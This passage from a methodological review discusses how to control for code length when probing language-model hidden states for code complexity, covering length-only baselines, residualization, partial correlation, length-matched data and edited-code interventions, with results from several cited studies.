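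Their probes also worked on a second benchmark without retraining, but a probe that tracked the step number might have done so too. The difference between layers is better evidence and suggests that the probe used more than position. For one of the two models, the AUC for predicting whether all tests would pass was about 0.65 at the first layer and 0.83 at the best one. However, a model may need several layers to encode position well.

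Researchers can also design random labels around a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes vectors from different points in a model's written reasoning and uses probes to predict which will recover the right answer when patched in elsewhere. Vectors from earlier positions succeed more often, so position is a confound. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering position. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks every other link. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

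The same approach would work for code. A researcher could shuffle complexity labels among methods of nearly equal length and train a new probe on them. This probe could learn how complexity rises with length, but nothing else about complexity. Its score would show how much a probe can gain from the length information in the vectors.

### Simple probes and other models

Hewitt and Liang's error analysis gives some support to the idea, shared by Karmakar and Robbes, that simple probes guard against spurious cues. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe often labelled singular names ending in *-s*, such as the "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. Their linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the larger probe detected signs of a plural and of a name separately and then combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do.

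A simple probe can guard against cues that it would have to combine, but not against length, which is a single cue. Making the probe even simpler doesn't help. Hewitt and Liang raised the selectivity of their linear probe to 33 points by limiting it to ten directions in the vectors, but a probe needs only one direction to use length. They also found that training on fewer sentences improved selectivity for parts of speech, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of random tags. But "longer methods are more complex" is also a general rule, so a probe could learn it from few examples too.

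Untrained models provide a different kind of baseline. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. The gap in selectivity was larger, with 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe on ELMo's layer relied less on recognising individual words. Two representations can therefore produce similar accuracy from different information, and comparing accuracy alone would make it look as if ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing useful for the task.

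An untrained model shows how well complexity can be predicted from the tokens and the network's design without any learning, and a text-only model such as BERT shows what training on code adds. Each baseline model needs to be probed for length as well as complexity, because the code model might score higher on complexity only by recording length more precisely.

A keyword count is a stricter text baseline than length. Counting `if`, `for`, `while`, `case` and `catch` would come close to a method's cyclomatic complexity without parsing the code. A probe that clearly beats length may still have recovered only a rough keyword count, which carries information about branches but not about how they are nested.

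### A baseline that sees only length

The most direct control for length is to predict the label from length and compare the score with the probe's. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same:

1. Count the tokens in each method with the tokeniser of the model under study, after any truncation. Models split code differently, so each one needs its own counts.
2. Use the same methods for training, tuning and testing as the probe, with the same filters and class boundaries.
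3. Fit a linear predictor to the token counts: linear regression for a numeric label, or logistic regression for classes.
4. Fit at least one flexible predictor as well, such as a set of decision trees or a small neural network, and tune it on the same data.
5. Score the predictors on the test methods with the probe's metric. If the study uses several random splits, compare the scores split by split, so that the difference has its own margin of error.

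The length-only baseline should be flexible because a straight line underestimates how well length can predict complexity. If the vectors contained no information about complexity except length, no probe could reliably beat the best possible length-only predictor, however the vectors encoded length. A probe's clear lead over a well-fitted flexible baseline is therefore evidence that the vectors contain other information about complexity. But a probe that scores below the baseline may still be using branches, just less effectively than the baseline uses length.

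Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) ran a baseline of this kind on brain scans in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. Their task was to predict whether each of 217 people was a man or a woman, and the confound was brain size. A classifier given only brain size reached an F1 score of 0.78 or 0.81, depending on how they measured size, compared with 0.5 for chance. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. A good score from the scans alone would therefore be weak evidence of differences in the shape of particular regions.

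### Subtracting length from the vectors

A length-only baseline leaves the probe's own input unchanged. Residualization instead removes length from the vectors before training the probe. For each entry *j* of the vector, the researcher fits a regression

h_j = a_j + b_j × length + e_j

and keeps only the remainder, e_j. A new probe then tries to predict the label from the remainders.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, by Carlo Di Cicco, combines this with a length-only baseline. Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and 2,560 entries per vector, received 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Di Cicco took the vector of the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, and trained a probe to predict from it whether the model's first attempt would pass the task's tests. About 40% of the first attempts passed.

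The probe rescaled the entries, compressed them into fewer dimensions that kept 95% of the variance, and then applied logistic regression. Di Cicco repeated the experiment on 50 random splits, each with 80% of the tasks for training. In each split, Di Cicco used only the training tasks to choose which of the last eight layers to use and how strongly to penalise large weights. Di Cicco also refitted the regression on prompt length for each split.

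| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.881 |
| Vectors with the linear effect of prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length, logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, small neural network | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, gradient boosting | 0.649 |
| Prompt length, random forest | 0.642 |

Even without residualization, the gap between the probe's AUC of 0.881 and the length-only AUC of 0.657 would be good evidence that the probe uses more than prompt length, because the flexible models found nothing in prompt length that logistic regression had missed. Removing length lowered the probe's AUC by only 0.039. That drop doesn't measure length's share of the signal, because AUCs aren't additive. Length alone gives an AUC 0.157 above chance, so the probe must have recovered much of that from other information correlated with length, such as signs of a task's difficulty.

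The reported confidence intervals, about ±0.01, cover variation between splits of the same 444 tasks. The uncertainty for a new set of tasks is larger.

Answer length could matter as well as prompt length. Di Cicco stopped each attempt after 1,024 tokens, so a task that needed a longer answer was likely to fail for that reason. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does not control for answer length, and Merzouk and colleagues found that a probe can partly predict it from the prompt's last token, so some of the 0.842 could reflect answer length. The probe also predicts correctness from task descriptions, rather than structure from methods, so the study is useful here for its design but provides no evidence that models represent complexity.

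### Why the regression must not see the test data

Removing length from the whole dataset before splitting it can push a probe below chance. Suppose that all simple methods in a dataset have 20 tokens and all complex ones have 100. A regression on the whole dataset makes the average residual equal for the two classes. If the complex methods in the training set have slightly higher residuals than the simple ones in some entry of the representation, those in the test set must have slightly lower ones to balance them. The probe learns to associate higher residuals with complexity, which is wrong for the test methods.

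Snoek and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated data that contained no signal. When the confound matched the target perfectly and the data had 1,000 features, removing the confound from the whole dataset gave an accuracy of 0%, where chance was 50%. On real brain scans, removing brain size from the whole dataset also pushed many results below chance. Fitting the regression on only the training data, then applying it to both the training and test data, brought the simulated results back to 50%. With this method, scores on real scans were lower than without any correction but still above chance.

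The bias can make a real effect disappear. Snoek and colleagues suspect this happened in an earlier brain study, where the result disappeared after correcting for reaction time. *Family lexicon*, a later study that matches language-model vectors to brain activity, uses the safer procedure to remove the effect of name length for people and places, which is similar to removing the effect of method length.

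### What a linear correction leaves behind

Residualization removes any linear relationship between each entry and length in the training data, but curved relationships can remain. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of methods with 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, and one entry records the base-10 logarithm of length, so its values are 1, 2 and 3. A straight line fitted to these points leaves remainders of about −0.41, +0.45 and −0.04. The entry no longer rises steadily with length, but it still separates the middle group from the other two.

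Complexity rises more slowly than length in Landman and colleagues' data, so a straight-line fit of complexity to length leaves residuals that are low for the shortest methods and high for mid-length ones. The corrected vectors have the same pattern, so even a linear probe could earn a positive score on them from length alone.

One remedy is to add nonlinear terms to the regression. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, which predicts personal traits from brain scans, removes both age and its square. For code, the logarithm of length is an obvious addition. Alternatively, the researcher can divide length into narrow bands and subtract each band's average vector from the vectors in that band.

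It also makes sense to check that the correction worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tests whether the brain data predict the confounds, sex and recruitment site, and whether the confounds predict the label, before and after each correction. The equivalent for code is to train a flexible model to predict length from the corrected vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors still contain information about length. In Di Cicco's experiment, any nonlinear information about prompt length left after correction can't explain the result alone, since even the flexible length-only models scored no higher than 0.657.

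### Partial correlation and pairs of equal length

Partial correlation adjusts the predictions instead of the vectors, so it needs no retraining. If *p* stands for the probe's predictions, *y* for the labels and *L* for length, it is

r(p, y given L) = (r_py − r_pL × r_yL) / √((1 − r_pL²)(1 − r_yL²))

Suppose that length and complexity correlate at 0.8. A probe whose output reflects only length, with some noise, might correlate at 0.95 with length and therefore at 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 with complexity. Its partial correlation with complexity, controlling for length, is 0. Another probe might have the same 0.76 correlation with complexity but correlate at only 0.8 with length, which gives a partial correlation of 0.33. Only the second probe's output contains information about complexity beyond what length provides.

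Research on software metrics uses the same adjustment. For example, *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) held the logarithm of line count constant. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) gives a detailed example for probes, using ordinary text. The probes predicted how many propositions, or minimal units of meaning, human annotators would find in a Wikipedia sentence. Longer sentences contain more propositions, much as longer methods contain more decisions.

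Li and colleagues trained linear probes on sentence vectors from three models, using 5,062 sentences, and tested them on 539 others. They compared the probes with token count, predicate count, and CPIDR, an established program that estimates the number of propositions from parts of speech. All correlations in the table are rank correlations. The last column gives the share of pairs that each predictor orders correctly, out of 2,341 pairs of test sentences with the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions.

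| Predictor | Raw correlation | Partial correlation | Equal-length pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM probe | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 4B probe | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B probe | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Token count | 0.810 | −0.042 | – |
| CPIDR | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Predicate count | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |

Token count has a higher raw correlation than two of the three probes, but controlling for length with partial correlation reverses the ranking. The probes keep correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, while token count drops to about zero, as it must, because it measures only length. The raw correlations alone could suggest that those two probes had found only length. CPIDR and the predicate count also drop, which is a real finding because either could have measured more than length.

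The equal-length pairs support this without any assumption about the shape of the relationship. Token count can't order two sentences with the same number of tokens, so guessing gives 50%. The probes were right about 67% to 71% of the time, which is well above chance but shows how much lower a probe's accuracy can be when length provides no information.

Length is least closely related to content in long sentences. Among sentences of 36 tokens or more, the token count's correlation with proposition count fell to 0.456, while the MiniLM probe's was still 0.724. But the probes also made their largest errors on these long sentences, and in the longest tenth of sentences they underestimated the count by 1.5 to 2.3 propositions on average. Long methods also vary widely in complexity, so a complexity probe may show a similar pattern.

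Careless preparation can inflate scores as well as depress them. Li and colleagues had to retract the results of a pilot study in which they had used the same 48 sentences to rescale the vectors and to evaluate the probe. Because the vectors had far more dimensions than there were sentences, this reuse let the probe effectively memorise the labels. The pilot gave a modern model a partial correlation of 0.58 and an older one, MiniLM, 0.14, but in the full study MiniLM had the highest partial correlation of the three models.

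### Asking what the vectors add

Comparing a probe's score with a baseline's can undervalue a representation that contains exactly what the baseline lacks. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of vectors that record a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. Most words are not, so a probe on these vectors would score lower than a baseline that sees the word, although the vectors contain the more interesting information.

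Their solution is to give the baseline to both probes. One probe reads the baseline B joined to the representation φ, and the other reads B joined to a row of zeros. The result is the difference in performance:

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

In conditional probing for code, the baseline B would be length, so the vectors would get credit only for what they add to it. This matters most for averaged vectors. Suppose an average records only the share of tokens that belong to decisions, such as `if`. A method with 10 decisions in 400 tokens has a lower share than `clamp`, which has 3 decisions in 36 tokens, so the share alone would rank the two wrongly by number of decisions. Multiplying the share by length gives the correct number. A simple comparison of scores might therefore put these vectors below the length-only baseline, but conditional probing would show that they add a great deal to length.

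Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information about parts of speech ELMo's layers hold beyond its basic word vectors. Subtracting the word vectors' result from each layer's gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent decline was in information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a later language model, the information that the word vectors lack also persisted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

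Snoek and colleagues argue against adding a confound to a classifier's inputs, because this can raise the overall score without making clear which inputs produced it. Inspecting the weights doesn't solve this, since an input with a large weight may be unrelated to the target. Their objection applies to the combined score, and conditional probing avoids it by subtracting the baseline's own score.

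The baseline B still has to include nonlinear functions of length. If B contains only the token count and the vectors contain its logarithm, some of the vectors' improvement over B will come from length. Using the token count, its logarithm and a set of length bands as B would remove most of this effect.

### When removing length removes structure

Snoek and colleagues divide the predictive information in a brain scan into "true signal", which is unrelated to the confound, and "confounded signal", which is shared with it. They have good reason to discard the shared part when the confound is brain size. But when the confound is code length, discarding the shared part also removes some information about the code's structure, because decision points make code longer.

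If each decision adds ten tokens and the number of decisions has a standard deviation of 3, decisions contribute a standard deviation of 30 tokens to length. If the length of the rest of the code varies independently with the same standard deviation, length explains half of the variance in complexity (900/1,800), entirely because decisions add tokens.

Now take a vector entry that counts decisions perfectly and has never depended on length in any other way. A probe on this entry has an R² of 1. Residualization subtracts 0.05 for every token, which turns the entry into

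0.5 × decisions − 0.05 × other tokens

apart from a constant. R² falls to 0.5. The correction has removed half of a perfect record of structure and mixed in the amount of unrelated code.

If length explains a share r² of the variance in complexity, a linear probe on fully residualized vectors can't score higher than 1 − r². The limit would be 0.60 for the Java methods of Landman and colleagues, and 0.29 for the mixed-language methods of Chin and Holmes. Even a low corrected R² of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible result on the second dataset. Dividing the corrected score by 1 − r² rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The increase in R² from conditional probing has the same limit. Partial correlation already includes such a rescaling, so a perfect probe would still score 1.

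Rescaling doesn't show whether the shared part comes from length or from structure. A probe that loses most of its score when length is removed may have relied on length, or on branches that account for most of the differences in length. A positive corrected score is good evidence of information beyond length, provided that the correction covers nonlinear effects of length. A score near zero is much weaker evidence that the vectors lack structural information, especially if length explains nearly all of the variance in the labels and leaves little to predict.

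Holding length constant also creates a new cue. Among methods with the same number of tokens, those with more decisions have fewer tokens left for other code, so a probe could identify them by their relative lack of plain assignments. A similar effect may explain why CPIDR ranked equal-length sentences incorrectly more often than correctly.

Discarding examples until length and label no longer correlate leaves the vectors unchanged, but it can introduce a bias in the opposite direction. When Snoek and colleagues discarded 40% to 46% of their participants to remove the correlation between brain size and sex, many scores rose, even though the classifier had less data and one fewer useful cue, because the discarded cases tended to be the difficult ones. In a simulated dataset they chose because it showed the effect strongly, the classifier got 75% of the discarded cases wrong but only 20% of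 those it kept. Researchers who discard methods to balance length can check for this bias by running the trained probe on the discarded methods.

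## Test data in which length cannot help

Discarding methods until length and complexity no longer correlate is a crude form of length matching, which means choosing data so that length carries no information about the label. On a well-matched test set, a predictor given only length can do no better than chance, so a probe that scores above chance must be using something besides length.

### Drawing a matched set

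For a complexity probe, matching takes five steps:

1. Count the tokens in each method with the tokeniser of the model under study, and sort the methods into narrow bands. The longest method in a band might be at most 10% longer than the shortest.
2. Count how many methods of each complexity class every band contains.
3. Drop the bands that lack a class.
4. In each remaining band, draw the same number of methods from every class at random. The rarest class sets that number.
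5. Train length-only baselines on the matched set, including a flexible one, and check that they score at chance on unseen methods. If they score higher, the bands are too wide.

The table shows an invented collection of 1,000 methods, half of them simple and half complex.

| Tokens | Simple methods | Complex methods | Drawn from each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | 420 | 60 | 60 |
| 100–109 | 80 | 440 | 80 |

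Even before matching, the two classes are the same size, but a rule that calls short methods simple and long ones complex is right for 860 of the 1,000 methods. The matched set has 120 methods in the first band and 160 in the second. The same rule is right for 140 of these 280, or 50%.

Researchers also have to decide whether to match the training data. A probe trained on ordinary methods may rely heavily on length, which only adds errors on a matched test set. Its score shows how well that probe does without help from length, and may understate what the vectors contain. A probe trained on matched methods has no reason to use length, so it better tests whether the vectors contain other information about complexity.

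Probing researchers used this design on English before anyone applied probes to code. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict the depth of a sentence's syntax tree, from 5 to 12 levels. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so the researchers sampled sentences to remove the correlation. One 22-token example has a depth of only 5. A linear classifier that used only sentence length then scored 18.1%, compared with 17.9% for always choosing the most common depth.

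One network in the study was trained to reproduce its input sentence. Probes on its vectors reached 99.3% accuracy on a length task with six classes, but only 35.6% on tree depth. An average of word vectors, which ignores word order, scored slightly higher on depth, at 37.1%. Matching for length therefore removed the benefit of knowing it, but the words alone still predicted depth far better than chance. The best network that had not learned from syntax trees reached 52.3% on depth, and an untrained network of the same design reached 46.2%, so matching for length doesn't replace the other baselines.

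### When a small difference in length is still a cue

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tried length matching on a code probe in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They used 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, each made up of a function with a security flaw and its fixed version. Linear probes on averaged vectors from 67 models scored every function, and a probe got a pair right if it scored the flawed version higher.

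Fixes usually add code, and the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of the pairs. Always picking the shorter version as the buggy one therefore beats every probe, the best of which is right about 83% of the time. For this reason, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked separately at the 564 pairs whose lengths differ by less than 5%. In these pairs, the median probe was right 78% of the time, and a baseline that used only word frequencies was right 64% of the time. They give the score for length alone as 50%.

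Their own counts contradict that last figure. The flawed version is longer in only 125 of the 1,000 pairs. Even if all of those were among the 564, the flawed version would be shorter in the other 439, so picking the shorter version would be right at least 78% of the time, as often as the median probe. A 5% difference would hardly matter between unrelated functions, whose lengths vary for many other reasons. But nearly everything else is the same within a pair, so the direction of even a tiny difference can reveal which version is flawed.

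The 125 pairs in which the fix removed code are better evidence. A probe that used only length would get nearly all of them wrong, but the median probe got 55% right. Combined with the overall scores, this implies that the probes were right on roughly 85% of the pairs in which the fix added code. If both kinds of pair counted equally, a length-only probe would score exactly 50% and the actual probes about 70%, so the probes seem to use something besides length.

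A score of 55% is still close to chance, and it has two possible explanations. The probes may have learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add, such as extra checks, which doesn't help when a fix removes code. Cichoń and Dmitruk prefer this explanation. Alternatively, length may have biased the probes towards the wrong answer while other information favoured the right one. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of pair would help to separate these explanations, but Cichoń and Dmitruk trained their probes on all pairs, where the length cue was available.

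### One length window for eleven languages

Matching also matters when researchers compare programming languages. Mitra and Kumar found that much of the apparent closeness between Python and other languages came from averaging over different numbers of tokens. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) returned to the question in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, where a pivot would be a language around which a model organises all the others. They took 7,735 correct solutions to competitive programming problems in 11 languages and averaged the token vectors from three code models.

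Mean solution length ranged from 279 characters in Python to 1,705 in Rust. Before matching, pairs of languages with a larger difference in length had less similar vectors, with absolute rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.49, depending on the model and layer. In CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, a language's mean length correlated much more strongly with its similarity to the English problem descriptions, and the correlation peaked at 0.88 and 0.96 respectively. In StarEncoder, the smallest model, it never exceeded 0.23.

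Diera and colleagues then kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters. Mean lengths ranged from 371 characters in C++ to 596 in Rust, a 1.61-fold difference, and every language still had at least 146 solutions. They also subtracted the average vector, because all the vectors pointed in similar directions. With both controls, no language was at the centre in all three models. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest from it.

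The paper doesn't report the correlations with length again after matching, which would have been the natural check, but its table of lengths allows a rough one. C++ has the shortest solutions in the window and Java some of the longest, yet both are far from English. Kotlin and JavaScript solutions are longer than C solutions but closer to English. The remaining differences in length are therefore unlikely to explain the ranking.

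Such a window would be much too wide for a complexity probe. It brings the languages' average lengths closer together, but individual solutions within it can still differ four-fold in length, and length could then predict complexity quite well. Diera and colleagues also matched length in characters rather than tokens, and the number of characters per token may differ between languages.

### Swapped tokens and misspelled types

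Researchers can also produce matched data by changing code instead of selecting it. For one of INSPECT's corrupted-code tasks, Karmakar and Robbes swapped a random pair of neighbouring tokens in half of the methods, so that `int foo = 4;` might become `int = foo 4;`. The swap leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so both classes have the same spread of lengths as long as a method's size doesn't affect whether it gets corrupted.

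BERT scored only 51.4% on this task, even though its vectors encode length well. With 2,000 test methods, that score can't be distinguished from guessing. CodeBERT scored 71.2% and GraphCodeBERT 69.4%. The other six code models scored between 50.1% and 54.8%.

The swap also leaves the set of tokens unchanged, so counting keywords or brackets can't help. Conneau and colleagues had done the same to neighbouring words in English sentences, and the average of word vectors, which ignores word order, scored 50.8%. CodeBERT's score is therefore good evidence that its vectors contain information about very local token order. However, CodeBERT's training included a similar exercise, telling original tokens from plausible replacements, and a model could become good at that without representing how branches and loops fit together.

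Misspelled types give a very different result. When the corruption turns `float` into `flaot`, BERT scores 89.9%, and the code models score between 88.8% and 95.9%. This is probably because `float` is common enough to be a single token, while `flaot` is split into several. This is an inference, since Karmakar and Robbes don't report how the models split the misspelled words.

If this is right, the corrupted methods are slightly longer, but length would still be nearly useless for detecting them. Suppose that a misspelling adds two tokens and that method lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 tokens. The best possible length cut-off would then be right about 51% of the time. The odd fragments are a much better cue, and a probe can use them without any information about the structure of the code. A third task, which replaces a comparison such as `<=` with an assignment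 such as `+=`, falls in between. The number of tokens probably stays the same, but the mix of operators changes, and BERT scores 65.3% against CodeBERT's 83.5%.

### Training on short methods and testing on long ones

In another design, the researcher trains a probe only on short methods (say, up to 100 tokens) and tests it only on long ones (say, 200 to 400 tokens). The idea is that a rule based on length should fail outside the range of lengths on which the probe learned it.

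A regression on length that fits short methods may also give reasonable predictions for long ones, because longer methods are still more complex on average. The test methods therefore need matching too, so that all complexity classes are equally common at each length. A classifier that had learned "longer means more complex" would then put nearly every test method in the highest class and score at chance. A probe that still did well would have to be using information other than length, in a form that stays much the same as methods grow.

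Failure is harder to interpret, because it can have several causes:

- The probe relied on length. Suppose that its output is the true number of decisions plus 0.05 for every token above the training average of 60. For a method of 300 tokens, it would predict 12 decisions too many.
- The vectors record structure in a way that depends on length. If an averaged vector records the share of tokens that belong to conditions, three decisions leave a trace ten times weaker in 360 tokens than in 36. The probe would then predict too few decisions, even if it had never used length as a shortcut.
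- The model cuts off long inputs, so some of the decisions never reach it.
- Long methods contain different kinds of code, such as set-up routines or the output of code generators.

So a low score shows neither that the probe used length nor that the vectors lack structural information. It helps to check the direction of the errors and whether the probe still ranks methods of equal length correctly. In the first two cases it would, even though its absolute predictions would be wrong, because the error is either the same for every method of a given length or stretches all the predictions by the same factor.

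The closest recent evidence on whether code probes transfer to new data comes from Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* They had two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write solutions to programming problems and then judge whether each solution was correct. A linear probe on the vector of the last token before this judgement predicted whether the solution would pass its tests. The researchers changed the programming language or the benchmark between training and testing the probe, but did not deliberately vary length.

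When the language changed among Python, C++ and Java, the probe's AUC fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss. The probability that the model gave to "yes, this is correct" predicted almost as well after the change as before, with an AUC of about 0.76 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.69 for gpt-oss in both settings. For gpt-oss, the probe therefore lost its whole advantage over this measure. Probes trained to predict whether the model's own judgement was right did even worse, with AUCs between 0.476 and 0.516 on a new benchmark.

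Length could contribute to some of these losses. In Diera and colleagues' data, the average Java solution is about three times as long as the average Python solution, so a change of language probably changes length as well. But it also changes the syntax, the vocabulary and the share of correct solutions, and Campos and colleagues don't separate these effects. Their results show that a code probe can lose much of its accuracy on new data. Failure on long methods is therefore less surprising, and it is weaker evidence about length in particular.

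For Qwen3-Coder, the study's probe at the end of the newly written code predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.895, and a probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached 0.891. Both had learned mainly which problems the model tends to solve. When Campos and colleagues compared only solutions to the same problem, the AUCs fell to 0.620 and 0.514. Holding the problem constant removed this confound, just as comparing code of equal length would remove the length confound from probes for complexity.

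### What matching costs

Matching discards data. In the invented collection above, it keeps 280 of 1,000 methods, and the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% grows from about 3 points to about 6. Diera and colleagues kept 75% of the C++ solutions but only 23% of those in Rust. A wider window, up to 1,500 characters, would have given them about 25% more solutions in the smallest group, but it would also have allowed larger differences in length.

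The number of classes strongly affects which methods a matched set can include. In the terse style of `clamp`, a method with nine decisions takes at least 96 tokens. A matched set with all ten of INSPECT's complexity classes would therefore lose nearly every length band below that, including most ordinary Java methods. Using two or three classes keeps more of the short methods, but each class then covers a wider range of complexity.

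The methods that remain are also unusual. Long simple methods and short complex ones make up 14% of the invented collection but half of the matched set. Many of the long simple methods may be set-up routines or generated code, like a larger `reset`, and the short complex ones may be unusually dense. A probe could do badly on them because such code is rare in the model's training data, or do well because of a peculiarity they share. Diera and colleagues limit their conclusions to code of comparable length, rather than each language's typical code, because their window favours the longer Python solutions and the shorter Java ones.

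Publishing the length of the methods in each class is therefore useful, whether or not the lengths match. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026), which studies how the complexity of training code affects a model's reasoning, gives the mean complexity and the mean number of logical lines for each of its datasets, because the two are correlated. Readers can then judge how large the confound might be, although publishing these figures doesn't remove it.

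Other cues remain even when lengths match perfectly. *A Small Leak Sinks All* (2025), a study of attacks on code models, computes two of them without parsing the code. It counts the lines that contain a keyword such as `if`, `for` or `while`, and it measures the deepest indentation by dividing the number of leading spaces by four. Researchers can remove indentation from Java, as Karmakar and Robbes did, but not from Python, where it is part of the syntax.

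Keyword counts are a bigger problem because they are nearly the same as cyclomatic complexity. If a researcher also matched methods on the number of `if`s, loops and other decision points, the methods would all have the same complexity, leaving nothing to predict. Length matching can therefore show that a probe detects information about decision points, but as long as cyclomatic complexity is the label, no choice of methods can show that the probe detects more than a keyword count.

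Nesting is a better label for that purpose, because it can change while the tokens stay the same:

```java
if (a) { x = 1; } if (b) { y = 1; }

if (a) { x = 1; if (b) { y = 1; } }
```

Both lines consist of the same 20 tokens and add two decisions to a method's complexity. Only the second line nests its second `if`, so it has three possible paths instead of four. Because the lines have the same length and keyword counts, a probe has to use the order of the tokens to distinguish them. A simple cue remains, since the nested version ends with two closing braces in a row. Adding a statement after the inner block of every nested example and after the second block of every flat one would remove that cue.

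## Editing the code or the model to see what is used

Baselines and length-matched data can show that a representation contains information about branches as well as length, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses that information. Researchers can intervene by editing the code or the model's vectors. Editing the code can also show which of its features a probe responds to.

### Information that a model holds but does not need

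Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task in which one property of the input was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to classify whether one English sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the control version, the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers.

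Probes still predicted tense from the networks' vectors with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. For networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data, with mixed tenses, probe accuracy was 80% to 83%. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers used random starting vectors instead, accuracy fell to 61% to 64%, which was still above chance and about the same for both kinds of training data.

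An artificial task gave a similar result. The networks classified pairs of strings by whether they began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. The *c* did not affect the answer, yet a probe detected its presence with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

Length could easily be incidental information of this kind, and so could a record of nesting.

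### Four versions of one method

Researchers can find out what a complexity probe responds to by editing methods so that length and complexity change separately. Adding plain statements increases only a method's length, while replacing plain statements with conditional ones of the same total length increases only its complexity. Applying neither edit, one of them, or both gives four versions of each method.

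```java
// Four assignments
void setup() { width = 640; height = 480; red = 255; blue = 255; }

// Two conditional assignments
void setup() { if (wide) width = 640; if (dark) red = 255; }
```

Both versions have 22 tokens, because each conditional assignment takes eight tokens, the same as two plain ones. The two longer versions have `left = 0; top = 0; zoom = 1; angle = 0;` at the end, which adds 16 tokens. The table shows what two imaginary probes would predict. One uses only length and has learned to add 1 for every 16 tokens, and the other uses only branches.

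| Version | Tokens | Complexity | Length-only probe | Branch-only probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four assignments | 22 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two conditionals | 22 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Four assignments, plus four more | 38 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Two conditionals, plus four assignments | 38 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding plain statements raises only the first probe's prediction, by 1, and adding conditions raises only the second's, by 2. A real probe will probably respond to both edits, and the sizes of the two responses show how much it relies on each cue. Because we're comparing versions of the same method, differences in author, project or subject can't explain the result.

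The fourth version shows whether the effect of a condition depends on length. The extra assignments lower the share of tokens that belong to conditions from 36% to 21%. If an averaged vector records only that share, a probe would predict a lower complexity for the longer version.

Token counts have to come from the model's own tokeniser, which might split `height` but not `wide`. The added statements should vary and resemble the rest of the code, or the probe may respond to an unusual run of assignments. The test also needs pairs of flat and nested code, because without them a probe that only counts the word `if` would pass.

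No published probing study appears to have run this test on a complexity probe. The closest work is on robustness, where researchers change a program and check whether a code model's answer changes. According to *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of such studies, about 65% of them insert dead code, which doesn't affect what the program does, and 58% alter the control flow. Inserting dead code such as a print statement makes the program longer without adding a branch. But some studies put the dead code inside a branch or loop that never runs, which increases both length and complexity.

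Researchers could also give the model the four versions and ask it, for example, what value `red` has after the method runs. Comparing the error rates would show whether extra length or extra branches make the task harder for the model, which a probe can't reveal.

### Commits as edits

Weissberg and colleagues used real edits to test whether language models rely on code metrics when looking for security flaws. They fine-tuned five models on PrimeVul, a collection of 224,533 C and C++ functions (6,062 of them vulnerable) from 755 projects, and compared the models with a conventional classifier given only 23 metrics for each function.

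The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The last column comes from the test with real edits.

| Predictor | Parameters | F1 | R² for changes in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.69 | 0.42 |
| 23 code metrics | 7 million | 20.32 | – |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.50 | 0.38 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.7 billion | 18.57 | about 0 |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.48 | 0.25 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7.2 billion | 17.09 | about 0 |
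| Random guessing | – | 4.42 | – |

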